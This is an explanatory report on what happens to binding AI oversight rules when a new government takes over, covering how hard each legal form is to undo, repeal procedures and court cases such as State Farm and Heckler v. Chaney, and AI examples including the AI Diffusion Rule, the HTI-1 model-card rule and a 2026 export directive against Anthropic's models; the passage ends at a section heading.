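# What happens to binding AI oversight rules when the government changes

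## Binding rules, enforcement and what a new government inherits

Governments regulate artificial intelligence partly through binding requirements, which are legal duties that an authority can enforce with a penalty, an order or the loss of a permission. A chip maker may need a license before it exports advanced processors, and an employer may have to tell job applicants that software will screen them. Such requirements usually outlast the government that made them, so a new president or prime minister becomes responsible for enforcing them, including any they campaigned against. An inherited rule is a binding requirement that a new government takes over in this way.

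A new government can enforce an inherited rule, formally remove it (rescission), or leave it in force and take no action against those who break it (nonenforcement). At least since Ronald Reagan succeeded Jimmy Carter in 1981, every American president who took over from the other party has moved quickly to suspend and undo the predecessor's rules, as Cedarbaum noted in *The Regulatory Transition* (2016). President Trump followed this pattern in January 2025 when he rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026) contrasts the 2024 Republican platform, which promised lighter regulation, with the administration's actions in June 2026, when it forced one AI company to withdraw its newest models and pressed another to limit a release. Taken alone, a government's public position on AI rules is therefore a poor guide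 to what its officials will do.

### What counts as a change of government

For inherited rules, a change of government means that new people take charge of enforcement. A new president, cabinet or governor counts, as does a new attorney general, the chief law officer of a country or US state, who decides which cases to bring. A new mayor also counts where a city enforces its own AI rules.

A new legislative majority can rewrite the law and question the people who apply it, but it does not choose whom an agency inspects or sues. In the US elections of November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress while a Republican president stayed in office, so the federal enforcers remain the same people. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine how federal agencies handle AI. Voters in some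 states did replace an enforcer, the attorney general, and WilmerHale advises companies to reassess their legal exposure there. Lawmaking and enforcement are less separate in parliamentary systems, where the majority normally chooses the cabinet.

### How hard each legal form is to undo

A rule's legal form largely determines whether a new government can drop it in an afternoon or needs months of procedure. In the United States, the forms from hardest to easiest to undo are statutes, final agency rules, interim final rules, presidential orders, memos to agencies, guidance and voluntary commitments.

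A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and a new president cannot repeal one alone. One example is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to distribute AI-generated intimate images without consent. The National Law Review cites the Act as a sign that Congress prefers narrow AI laws. A new governor likewise cannot repeal a state statute alone, such as California's SB 53, which regulates frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

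Below statutes come the rules that agencies make with power delegated by Congress. A valid rule of this kind binds everyone to the same extent as a statute, and it binds the agency too, as Bowers and Sheffner explain in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (2021). To remove it, the agency must in effect make a new rule, normally by notice and comment: it publishes a proposal, takes comments from the public and answers the significant ones before the change becomes final. The Commerce Department used a final rule in January 2026 to loosen its policy on chip exports to China. The Federal Register's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption that officials will deny a license with case-by-case review. Timing matters a great deal at this level. If the old government has not finished a rule by the day it leaves, the new president may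 be able to stop it at once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration's Regulations?*

An interim final rule has the same legal force as a final rule, but the agency issues it before taking public comments and may replace it after reading them. It ranks slightly lower for that reason, though removing it still takes a new rule. An AI example is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and for the weights of some AI models (the learned numbers that make a trained model work).

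A presidential order is much easier to remove. It directs the executive branch, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models before release. Although executive orders are easy to revoke, presidents have not revoked most of those issued since 1937.

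Memos to agencies require even less formality. In January 1981, Reagan sent a memo telling agencies to postpone for 60 days rules that were about to take effect. In a 2009 memo, Barack Obama's chief of staff asked agencies only to "consider" doing so, the Congressional Research Service recounts. In a similar internal instruction in May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, told its enforcement officials not to apply the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

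Guidance explains how an agency interprets the law. It has no legal force of its own, and the agency can issue or withdraw it without public comment. On the day of that instruction, the bureau also published three guidance documents on AI chips, including a warning about certain advanced processors made in China, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The last category is voluntary commitments, such as the agreements under which AI developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office, evaluate their models for national-security risks. Either side can withdraw from these commitments. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) classes such arrangements as "soft law", which is quick to set up and carries no legal penalty for firms that deviate.

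The ranking measures how hard a text is to remove, not how much effect it has, and a statute that nobody enforces may have less effect than a phone call from the White House.

### From legal text to what firms do

A law's effect depends on four things: its text, the government's stated position, enforcement and compliance. The text sets the duty. The stated position is whether the government publicly says it will enforce, relax, repeal or ignore the rule. Enforcement is what authorities do to secure compliance, through inspections, demands for information, lawsuits, penalties, orders and settlements. Compliance is whether firms follow the rule. Each of the four can change while the others stay the same.

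On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The rule's text stayed the same until the formal rescission took effect on November 19, 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. The rescission did not change enforcement of the old licensing scheme, because the rule "has never been enforced", according to a line from the rescinding document quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

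A government can also change its stated position while another government's rules stay in force. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order intended to halt state-by-state regulation of AI. Five months later, the National Law Review reported that Utah's disclosure law and Illinois's laws on biometrics and employment were still in effect because the federal government had not completed the steps needed to displace them.

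In New York City, enforcement of an AI rule is changing while its text stays the same. Local Law 144 has governed automated hiring tools since July 2023. In December 2025, auditors for the State Comptroller found significant gaps in the city's enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, then got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making, among other subjects. Some of the increased activity stems from the City Council's new ban on personalized pricing, and has to be separated out to judge whether a new government enforces an old rule harder.

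Companies may also comply with government requests that the law doesn't require them to follow. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, and that the company agreed but objected to the practice as a long-term default. No rule required OpenAI to agree. A firm might comply anyway because, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, developers may be formally free to release a model over the government's objections but know they could face legal and financial backlash.

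### Two kinds of enforcement gap

An enforcement gap is the difference between a government's stated position on a rule and its observed enforcement. A gap exists whether the government enforces the rule less than it said it would or more. By that definition, the AI Diffusion Rule shows no gap despite its 18 months in limbo, because officials said they would not enforce it and they did not.

A government can uphold a rule in words but neglect it in practice. Local Law 144 is a fair example. Before the audit, the city kept the law in force and an agency in charge of it, but enforcement fell short. Gaps like this are easy to miss because no one announces them, and it took auditors to document this one. Federal chip controls that predate the Diffusion Rule may be another example. According to Mondaq, the Commerce Department indicated in May 2025 that it would enforce those controls aggressively,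 but WilmerHale mentions reports that the department later paused an investigation into suspected chip smuggling. A single reported pause is weak evidence of neglect, because agencies sometimes have good reasons to suspend investigations.

A government can also profess a light touch and make heavy demands. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for releasing them. Ten days later, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic then switched both models off for every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the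 government's letter gave no specifics of the security concern. The company understood the concern to be about a narrow method of getting around Fable's safeguards, which had exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30. According to a letter from the Commerce Secretary, described in the Reuters article *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The episode therefore began with a binding order and ended with commitments of the kind ranked lowest among legal forms.

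The size of this gap is debatable, because it depends on which statement counts as the government's position. Section 3(c) limits only what the order itself authorizes, and section 5 preserves the powers that departments already hold under other laws, including export controls. The order also refers to new national security considerations. A defender of the administration could say that its position was always light regulation except where security is at stake, and that the directive is consistent with this. A critic would answer that an exception wide enough to take a commercial product away from all its users leaves little of that position intact.

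The cases sort as follows.

| Requirement and period | In force? | Said to be enforced? | Actually enforced? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order on AI, after January 2025 | No | No | No | CNAS |
| AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 to November 2026 | Yes | No | No | Holland & Knight |
| New York City's Local Law 144, up to the audit of December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Weakly | National Law Review |
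| New York City consumer protection law, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, and increasingly | WilmerHale |
| Chip export controls older than the Diffusion Rule, from May 2025 | Yes | Yes, aggressively | Disputed | WilmerHale |
| Government clearance before a frontier model's release, June 2026 | No general requirement | No, review is voluntary | Case by case, through an export directive and a request | Reuters |

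### Why people disagree about inherited rules

Two principles conflict here, and most people hold both. The first is that elections exist to change policy. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the 2023 executive order on AI, and the party's candidate repealed it after winning. If a new government had to enforce every inherited rule as vigorously as its predecessor did, voters would have less to decide. Agencies also cannot pursue every breach, so all governments choose priorities.

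The other principle is that law binds until someone lawfully changes it. An agency that rescinds a rule must give good reasons, address the facts behind the old policy and consider those who relied on it, and a court can review whether it has done so. Bowers and Sheffner set out these duties in detail. A government that just stops enforcing the rule gets much the same result and may never have to explain why. Meanwhile, firms that keep obeying the rule bear costs that their less scrupulous rivals avoid.

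The electoral argument is strongest for presidential orders, which one president issued alone and the next can revoke alone. It is weaker against a statute, because voters elected the legislature too. It gives little support to demands that nobody put to the voters. Executives at frontier AI companies told Politico that the ad hoc demands of 2026 did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed, according to Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026). The executives have an obvious interest in saying so, but they object to the method as much as the burden, and Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it does so under a statute with a clear and fair process.

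American law lets an agency with "good cause" issue a rule first and take public comments afterwards, so a government that learns of a dangerous flaw does not always have to wait months to act. The agency must still publish the rule, so other companies can read it, unlike a letter sent to one company.

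## How a new government formally removes or suspends a rule

A new American administration has seven main ways to undo the rules it inherited, ranging from a signature (the quickest) to an act of Congress (the slowest). Most of the difficulty arises because undoing a rule generally takes the same process as making it, which the legal blog Take Care (2018) describes as a symmetry between regulation and deregulation.

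### Revoking a presidential order

A president revokes a predecessor's order by signing a new one that names it, as President Trump did with the 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. The revocation takes effect at once.

Revoking an executive order removes only the order itself. Rules that agencies made while carrying it out stay in force until the agencies remove them, because those rules rest on powers that Congress gave the agencies. Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump told his advisers to identify any actions taken under it that conflicted with his own policy. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) noted that it was unclear what this meant for final rules that drew on the order.

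Presidents can also order agencies to repeal rules, but agency officials still have to write each repeal and may do little. In early 2025 Trump told agencies to eliminate ten rules for every new one, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*. In April he gave 11 agencies less than six months to attach expiry dates to potentially all their rules under certain statutes. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Deregulatory Playbook* reports that after a year only two of the 11 had issued rules in response, both late. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission picked 53 rules, most of them obsolete or redundant, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to keep most of its own.

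### Freezing unfinished rules

On inauguration day, the White House usually sends agencies a memo about pending rules. Agencies hold back rules they have not yet sent to the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and withdraw those sent but not yet published. For published rules that have not yet taken effect, the memo typically asks agencies to consider a 60-day delay.

A new government can impose a freeze within hours, but the freeze fails when a rule is further along than the new officials assumed. State Impact Center's *It Is Time to Talk About the Biden Administration's Record in Court* recounts that in 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) withdrew a rule on mercury from dental offices. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued because the agency had not taken public comments first, and the EPA soon restored the rule. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington,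 the D.C. Circuit, held in *Humane Society v. USDA* that once the Office of the Federal Register has put a rule on public display, the agency must give notice and take public comments before withdrawing it, even if the Register has not yet printed it. That cut-off was earlier than many officials had expected.

### Postponing a rule's start

An agency may try to delay the date when a final rule starts to apply. Officials like this option because it requires only a short notice and gives them time to write a repeal. But the agency needs legal authority to delay a rule, just as it does to issue one.

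In *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA has no inherent power to suspend its own rules and must find that authority in a statute. The agency had suspended parts of a 2016 rule on methane leaks from oil and gas sites for 90 days while it reconsidered them. Besides claiming inherent power, it relied on a section of the Clean Air Act that allows a three-month pause during certain reconsiderations. The court found that the section did not apply because it requires that objectors had no practical chance to raise an important point during the comment period, and the oil and gas companies had had that chance.

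Agencies often cite section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act. It lets an agency postpone the effective date of a rule while a court reviews it. In 2017 the Interior Department used it to delay a rule on mining royalties that had already taken effect, though companies did not yet have to comply with it. *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll 2021), a study of the first Trump administration's record in court, reports that a federal court in California ruled that the section covers effective dates and not later compliance dates. Agencies did especially badly in cases about delays in that period, winning only 6 percent of them.

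### Repeal by notice and comment

A full repeal normally goes through notice and comment. If the rule is significant, the White House reviews the draft before the agency publishes it. The public then has a month or two to comment, and opponents can sue once the agency issues the final rule.

Shapiro (2019), in *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law*, puts the minimum time to make a significant rule at 47 to 95 months. Even the low end is nearly a full presidential term. Other scholars dispute that delays are generally this serious. An agency in a hurry can repeal a rule within a year, but it may then have too little evidence to defend the repeal. Shapiro argues that judges are more willing to accept a change to a rule than its repeal. An agency that changes a rule has to justify its choice among reasonable options, while one that repeals a rule must show that the problem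 needs no rule at all.

### The passive-restraint rule

The leading case on repeal concerns car safety. The Department of Transportation required seat belts in all new cars from 1967, but too few people wore them, so it turned to passive restraints, which are airbags and automatic belts that work without any action by the occupant. President Ford's transportation secretary suspended the plan in 1976 because he expected public resistance. President Carter's secretary disagreed and issued a new requirement within months of taking office. It would apply to large cars from the 1982 model year and to all cars by 1984, and manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts. The department's safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

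Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981. In February his transportation secretary reopened the rule, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. In April NHTSA delayed the first deadline by a year, to September 1982, and proposed a repeal. After taking written comments and holding hearings, it rescinded the whole requirement in October.

NHTSA argued that the facts had changed. In 1977 it had expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 they planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them off. NHTSA said it could no longer predict that belt use would rise by even 5 percentage points, and that such a small benefit did not justify a cost of about $1 billion.

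The insurer State Farm and an insurance trade association sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, Justice White (1983) wrote that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for repealing a rule, because a repeal reverses the agency's own earlier judgment about how to carry out the law. He rejected carmakers' argument that courts should treat a repeal as leniently as a decision never to make a rule. Courts instead review a repeal under the same test as a new rule, which is whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". An agency fails this test if, for example, it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

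All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had not properly considered airbags. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, which it still considered effective, but it had not discussed that option. Its lawyers offered reasons in court, including doubts about airbags in small cars, but Justice White held that a court may uphold a decision only on the reasons the agency itself gave.

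The justices split five to four on automatic belts. Drivers of Volkswagen Rabbits had used automatic belts 84 percent of the time and manual belts 34 percent. NHTSA discounted these figures because the Rabbits with automatic belts would not start if the belt was detached, and because their buyers were not typical. Justice White accepted that the agency could judge how far the figures applied to other cars. But he found that it had overlooked drivers' inertia, which favors automatic belts because they keep working until someone detaches them, while manual belts must be fastened on every trip. NHTSA had also failed to explain why it did not require belts that cannot be detached.

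Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four justices, thought the explanation on detachable belts was good enough. He connected the reversal to the election of a president from another party, which he called "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise a rule's costs and benefits. In a footnote, he added that a new administration may not refuse to enforce laws it disapproves of.

The Court sent the question back to NHTSA without reinstating the requirement, and said the agency had enough justification to suspend the rule during further study, but not to rescind it. In July 1984 the same administration that had repealed the requirement restored it in essentially the same form, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*. The requirement applied to 10 percent of the cars each manufacturer built after September 1, 1986, and to all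 cars built after September 1, 1989. A clause in the new rule would cancel it if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws by April 1989. An appeals court upheld the requirement in 1986. Although the insurers had won their case, the first deadline had moved from September 1981 to September 1986.

### How much explanation a reversal needs

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Fox* (2009), a new government can change an agency's policy without proving that the old one was wrong. The Federal Communications Commission had started to treat single swear words on television as violations after years of tolerating them. The Court held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position, that the statute allows the new policy and that there are good reasons for it. The agency does not have to show that these reasons are better than the old ones. It must explain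 more if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied on the old policy.

In *DHS v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that the first Trump administration had not adequately justified ending a program that protected from deportation immigrants who had come to the United States as children. The Department of Homeland Security had given a reason for ending the benefits that came with the program, but not for ending the protection from deportation, and it had not considered the people who had planned their lives around the program. The program had begun as a memo, so an agency's duty to explain a reversal can extend to policies that never went through notice and comment.

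An agency's own estimates can make this duty hard to meet. In 2015 the EPA calculated that its limits on smoke from wood heaters would bring net benefits of $3 billion to $7 billion. Davis Noll argues that an agency honestly repealing such a rule has to admit that the public will lose those benefits. Agencies had not dealt adequately with costs and benefits in just over a quarter of the first-term cases they lost for poor reasoning.

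### Skipping public comment

The "good cause" exception lets an agency repeal a rule without taking public comments when they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency can then repeal the rule as soon as it has written the document. The exception suits emergencies and minor corrections, and agencies that use it to avoid a slow procedure tend to lose in court.

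In April 2025 Trump told agencies to identify rules that conflicted with ten recent Supreme Court decisions and to repeal them without notice and comment. His budget office added that comments on an unlawful rule would be "superfluous". But people often disagree about whether a rule is unlawful, and comments are one way to find out. Agencies mostly didn't follow the instruction. Just Security found that they took comments on many of the year's most significant repeals, although some agencies stretched other exceptions to the notice-and-comment requirement, such as those for foreign affairs and internal procedure.

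A court may uphold a rule even if the agency skipped a stage of the rulemaking process. *DOL Prevails Over AFL-CIO's Union Disclosure Rule Challenge* (Brill, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge upheld a Labor Department rule on union disclosures that the department had finalized from a six-year-old proposal without a new round of comments. A new government may therefore be able to save time by completing a proposal that its party left unfinished.

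### Cancellation by Congress

The Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recent rule without having to explain why. Agencies must send each new rule to both houses and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, before it can take effect. Members then have about 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a resolution of disapproval. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution during its fast-track period, so it needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes most bills need in practice. If both houses pass it and the president signs it, the law treats the rule as if it had never taken effect.

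Presidents seldom sign resolutions cancelling their own agencies' rules, so the Congressional Review Act matters most after a change of party, the situation its look-back provision was written for. If an agency submits a rule during the last 60 working days of a congressional session, the next session gets a new period in which to cancel it, starting on its 15th working day. After an election, this usually covers rules submitted since the previous summer. Congress had used the Act only once before 2017, against a rule on workplace injuries, but it cancelled 16 rules in 2017 and 2018.

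A cancellation also limits later governments. The agency may not issue the rule again in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a law that allows it. The Act doesn't define the phrase, and courts have said little about it, so an agency takes a legal risk with any replacement that resembles the original. But if an agency repeals its own rule, a later government can issue it again without a new law.

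The Act cannot be used against older rules, and it covers only actions that count as rules. GAO issues opinions on whether an action counts as a rule, including one in 2026 on the AI Diffusion Rule. In 2025 the EPA sent Congress several waivers that allow California to set its own vehicle emission standards, and Congress voted to cancel them. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled against the EPA's move to open the waivers to cancellation, according to *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves* (Goldberg, 2026).

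### Repeal by statute

A government can remove a duty that Congress wrote into law only by getting another law passed, which normally takes 60 votes in the Senate. This can take years, and it often fails even when one party controls Congress and the presidency. Republicans controlled both in 2017 and still could not repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The administration then narrowed the law's coverage through a series of agency rules, as Davis Noll notes, and each of those rules could be challenged in court.

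### How often first-term repeals lost in court

Davis Noll's study uses a tally she kept at the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University. It covers 278 cases that challenged executive agencies' policies and ended before January 20, 2021. The agencies won 65 of them, or 23 percent, compared with about 70 percent in studies of earlier governments. They won 13 of the 79 cases about deregulation, or 16 percent. Davis Noll defines deregulation as any action that reduces regulatory requirements.

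Davis Noll's study counts a loss when a court ruled against the agency or when the agency withdrew its policy after someone sued. Earlier studies did not count withdrawals, but excluding them raises the win rate only to 26 percent. The study leaves out executive orders, CRA cancellations, independent agencies, and lawsuits that courts dismissed without deciding whether the agency had followed the law. A dismissal usually leaves the agency's policy in place, so the study measures how agencies did when judges reached the legal question, not how many repeals survived. The study also counts parallel lawsuits over the same policy separately. The Institute's online version combines them and also gives a win rate of 23 percent, with 57 wins and 188 losses after later reversals, according to its explanatory note, which is copied in the link collection *Cases & Legislation*.

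Courts found that agencies had exceeded or violated their statutes in 117 cases, explained themselves poorly in 78 and wrongly skipped notice and comment in 26. Davis Noll treats the last two as procedural failures. Some cases involved both, so between 78 and 104 of the roughly 186 court losses, or 42 to 56 percent, involved procedural failures. These figures cover all of the administration's policies, including new immigration restrictions, not only its repeals.

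Haste explains some of the Trump administration's court losses over deregulation. In October 2018, Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court* counted one win for deregulation against 18 losses or retreats. But the overall win rate barely improved as officials gained experience, reaching 25 percent in spring 2019 before falling back. Judges' politics also mattered, with agencies winning 45 percent of cases before Republican appointees and 16 percent before Democratic appointees. Even 45 percent is well below the 68 percent or more that earlier studies found when judges shared the government's politics.

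The exact rate may not be reliable. The Institute filed briefs in several of the cases it counted, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump Environmental Record Marked by Big Losses, Undecided Cases* notes that the administration's win rate in environmental cases depends on which lawsuits one includes. Opponents also choose which policies to fight, and most major federal rules go unchallenged.

### The repeals of 2025 and 2026

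In its second term, the Trump administration has often argued that inherited rules were unlawful from the start. Just Security attributes this to *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. If courts agree that an agency never had the power to make a rule, a later government cannot restore it without new legislation. If they disagree, the agency may have little else to defend its repeal with, because some repeals came with hardly any analysis. The Energy Department, for instance, gave little economic support for rescinding more than 20 water and energy conservation standards.

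Courts had settled few of these disputes by January 2026, when GW Regulatory Studies Center wrote that most of the administration's extensions of executive power faced legal challenges. The administration has since lost several cases. In June a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously refused to let the EPA abandon a 2024 limit on soot, according to WSOC-TV's *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule*. Republican-led states had sued to overturn the limit, and the EPA had asked the court to strike it down, which would have removed the limit without the agency having to repeal it. *DC Judge Undoes IRS Wind, Solar Tax Credit Limitations* (Setty, 2026) reports that another judge threw out a tax notice restricting credits for wind and solar projects the same month. The judge found that the government had not adequately considered reliance on the earlier policy or explained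 the change.

The same duties apply when a government makes the law stricter. In November a judge struck down a July rule limiting how long foreign students and journalists could stay in the United States. He found that the Department of Homeland Security had not properly weighed the costs of giving up the existing system or considered less restrictive options, according to Republic World's *US Judge Strikes Down Trump Administration Rule Restricting Stays for Foreign Students*.

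News reports of individual rulings cannot give a success rate comparable to the first-term figure. What happens when the government loses may also change. In October the administration asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may strike down a rule for everyone (Foretek 2026, *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*). If the Court says they may not, a successful lawsuit against a repeal might protect only the people who brought it.

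### An AI rule that outlasted the order

The clearest example in AI policy of a rule surviving the revocation of a related order is HTI-1, issued by the health department's technology office, ONC. It requires developers who supply predictive tools as part of certified health record systems to disclose how those tools work. Hospitals use such tools to predict, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate. The rule defines predictive tools broadly, as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains.

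The disclosures are often called "model cards". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists their contents, including who developed and funded the tool, its purpose, which uses are out of scope, and what data the developer trained and tested it on. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based doctors use certified systems, according to the National Law Review. A developer that wants to sell to them has a strong reason to comply.

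ONC proposed the HTI-1 rule in April 2023, six months before President Biden signed his AI order. The rule took effect in March 2024, and developers had to comply with its AI provisions from December 31, 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. Trump revoked Biden's order three weeks later, but the rule stayed in force because it rested on ONC's own statutory powers. It was also too old for Congress to cancel under the Congressional Review Act's look-back provision, so removing it required notice and comment.

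ONC started that process in late December 2025 with a proposal called HTI-5. It would remove 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revise seven, and one revision would eliminate the model cards. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC argued that nobody had shown the cards to be clinically useful and that removing them fits the White House's AI policy. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in its comments, which it sent on February 27, the deadline. In late August 2026, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* page still presented the removal as a proposal. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* specifies that the AI change would apply only once a final rule takes effect, so the duty to provide model cards was still in force 19 months after the order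 was revoked.

If ONC finalizes the removal and someone sues, both sides could cite *State Farm*. ONC could point out that an agency may repeal a rule whose benefits are seriously uncertain if it explains why. Opponents could answer that developers had been subject to the duty for only a year when ONC proposed to end it, and that the Court expected an agency to justify repealing a rule without first looking for more evidence. They could also ask whether ONC had considered a shorter model card, much as the insurers asked about airbags.

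The proposed HTI-5 rule would also relax enforcement of the older rule, HTI-1. ONC would not use its direct review powers against developers whose only violation was missing HTI-1's January 1, 2026 deadline, according to Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability*.

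## How a rule stays in force but goes unenforced

A government that finds repeal too slow can leave a rule on the books and stop enforcing it. *Accountability for Nonenforcement* (Velikonja, 2018) compares nonenforcement with the other ways a president can deregulate. Passing a statute or formally repealing a rule can take years, while nonenforcement starts as soon as officials stop opening cases. Officials don't have to publish reasons, and courts seldom review their decisions not to enforce.

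The main drawback of nonenforcement is that the next government can start enforcing the rule again. Velikonja concludes that if a temporary change is good enough, nonenforcement is always better than a new rule or statute for a government that wants quick results and no lawsuits. Lawyers have openly recommended this approach. As the first Trump administration prepared to take office, the law firm Kelley Drye publicized a proposal for an executive order suspending enforcement of certain rules, since final rules would be harder to rescind.

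### Why courts rarely review a refusal to enforce

The main legal protection for nonenforcement comes from a case in which prisoners sentenced to death in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of certain drugs for lethal injection. The FDA had approved the drugs for medical purposes only, and the prisoners argued that using them to kill people broke federal drug law. They wanted the agency to put warnings on the labels, seize the drugs from state prisons and recommend that prosecutors charge the distributors.

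The FDA refused. It doubted that it had authority over executions and said it could decline to act even if it had that authority. It generally pursued unapproved uses of drugs only when it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud. An appeals court ordered the agency to act, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), Justice Rehnquist wrote that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge what agencies do or fail to do, except for decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion, and Rehnquist put refusals to enforce under that exception. An agency has to judge whether someone broke the law, whether it would win a case and whether its staff and money would do more good elsewhere, and it knows more about these things than a judge does. An agency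 that does nothing also isn't using its power against anyone's liberty or property. Rehnquist compared a refusal to enforce to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges, which American courts have long left to the executive.

Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it must act. Rehnquist's example was a labor law under which the Labor Secretary "shall" investigate complaints about union elections and sue if there is probable cause to believe someone broke the law. The drug law only authorized the FDA to investigate. In a footnote, the Court also left open the possibility of judicial review when an agency has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abdicates its legal duties.

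*State Farm*, decided two years before *Heckler*, requires an agency to explain to a court why it repealed a rule. Under *Heckler*, an agency usually doesn't have to explain why it is not enforcing the same rule. Deacon (2010) argues in *Deregulation Through Nonenforcement* that this difference gives deregulating presidents a reason to manipulate enforcement, which hides their policy choices from the public. He proposes that courts review rulemaking less strictly, so that governments have less reason to avoid it. This would also weaken scrutiny of repeals.

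### Announced and quiet nonenforcement

The *Heckler* footnote makes announcing nonenforcement riskier than practicing it quietly. The Obama administration publicly promised not to deport certain groups of immigrants who lacked legal status. Texas and 25 other states sued over one program, DAPA, and a federal appeals court blocked it. Because the program covered a whole category of people, the court treated it as something close to a rule, which should have gone through notice and comment. The Supreme Court split evenly, so that ruling stood.

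A policy of not enforcing a rule sometimes works only if the government announces it. Almost two million people were eligible for Obama's earlier program for immigrants who had arrived as children, and officials could not reach them all privately. The Commerce Department likewise told chip exporters publicly that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

Where few companies are involved, officials may not need to announce that they have stopped enforcing a rule. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau brought 66 enforcement actions in the year to March 2017. Mick Mulvaney became its acting director that November, and by the following spring the bureau had brought only one action under him, against the bank Wells Fargo, according to Velikonja. The bureau never said that it had stopped enforcing the law. The count covers only a few months, and new directors often review cases before filing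 them, but these factors probably don't fully explain a fall from more than five actions a month to almost none.

Officials may also play down the change. The Department of Housing and Urban Development froze enforcement actions against local governments and businesses under Secretary Ben Carson and sidelined officials who worked on civil rights cases. Carson's spokesman called the changes routine for a new administration.

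Velikonja argues that the law on nonenforcement favors small groups with good lawyers. Banks can learn of a quiet change in enforcement through their contacts at an agency, while millions of immigrants need a public announcement, which opponents can challenge in court. The same reasoning applies to frontier AI developers, who are few enough that an official could tell each of them directly.

### Staff cuts, referrals and dropped cases

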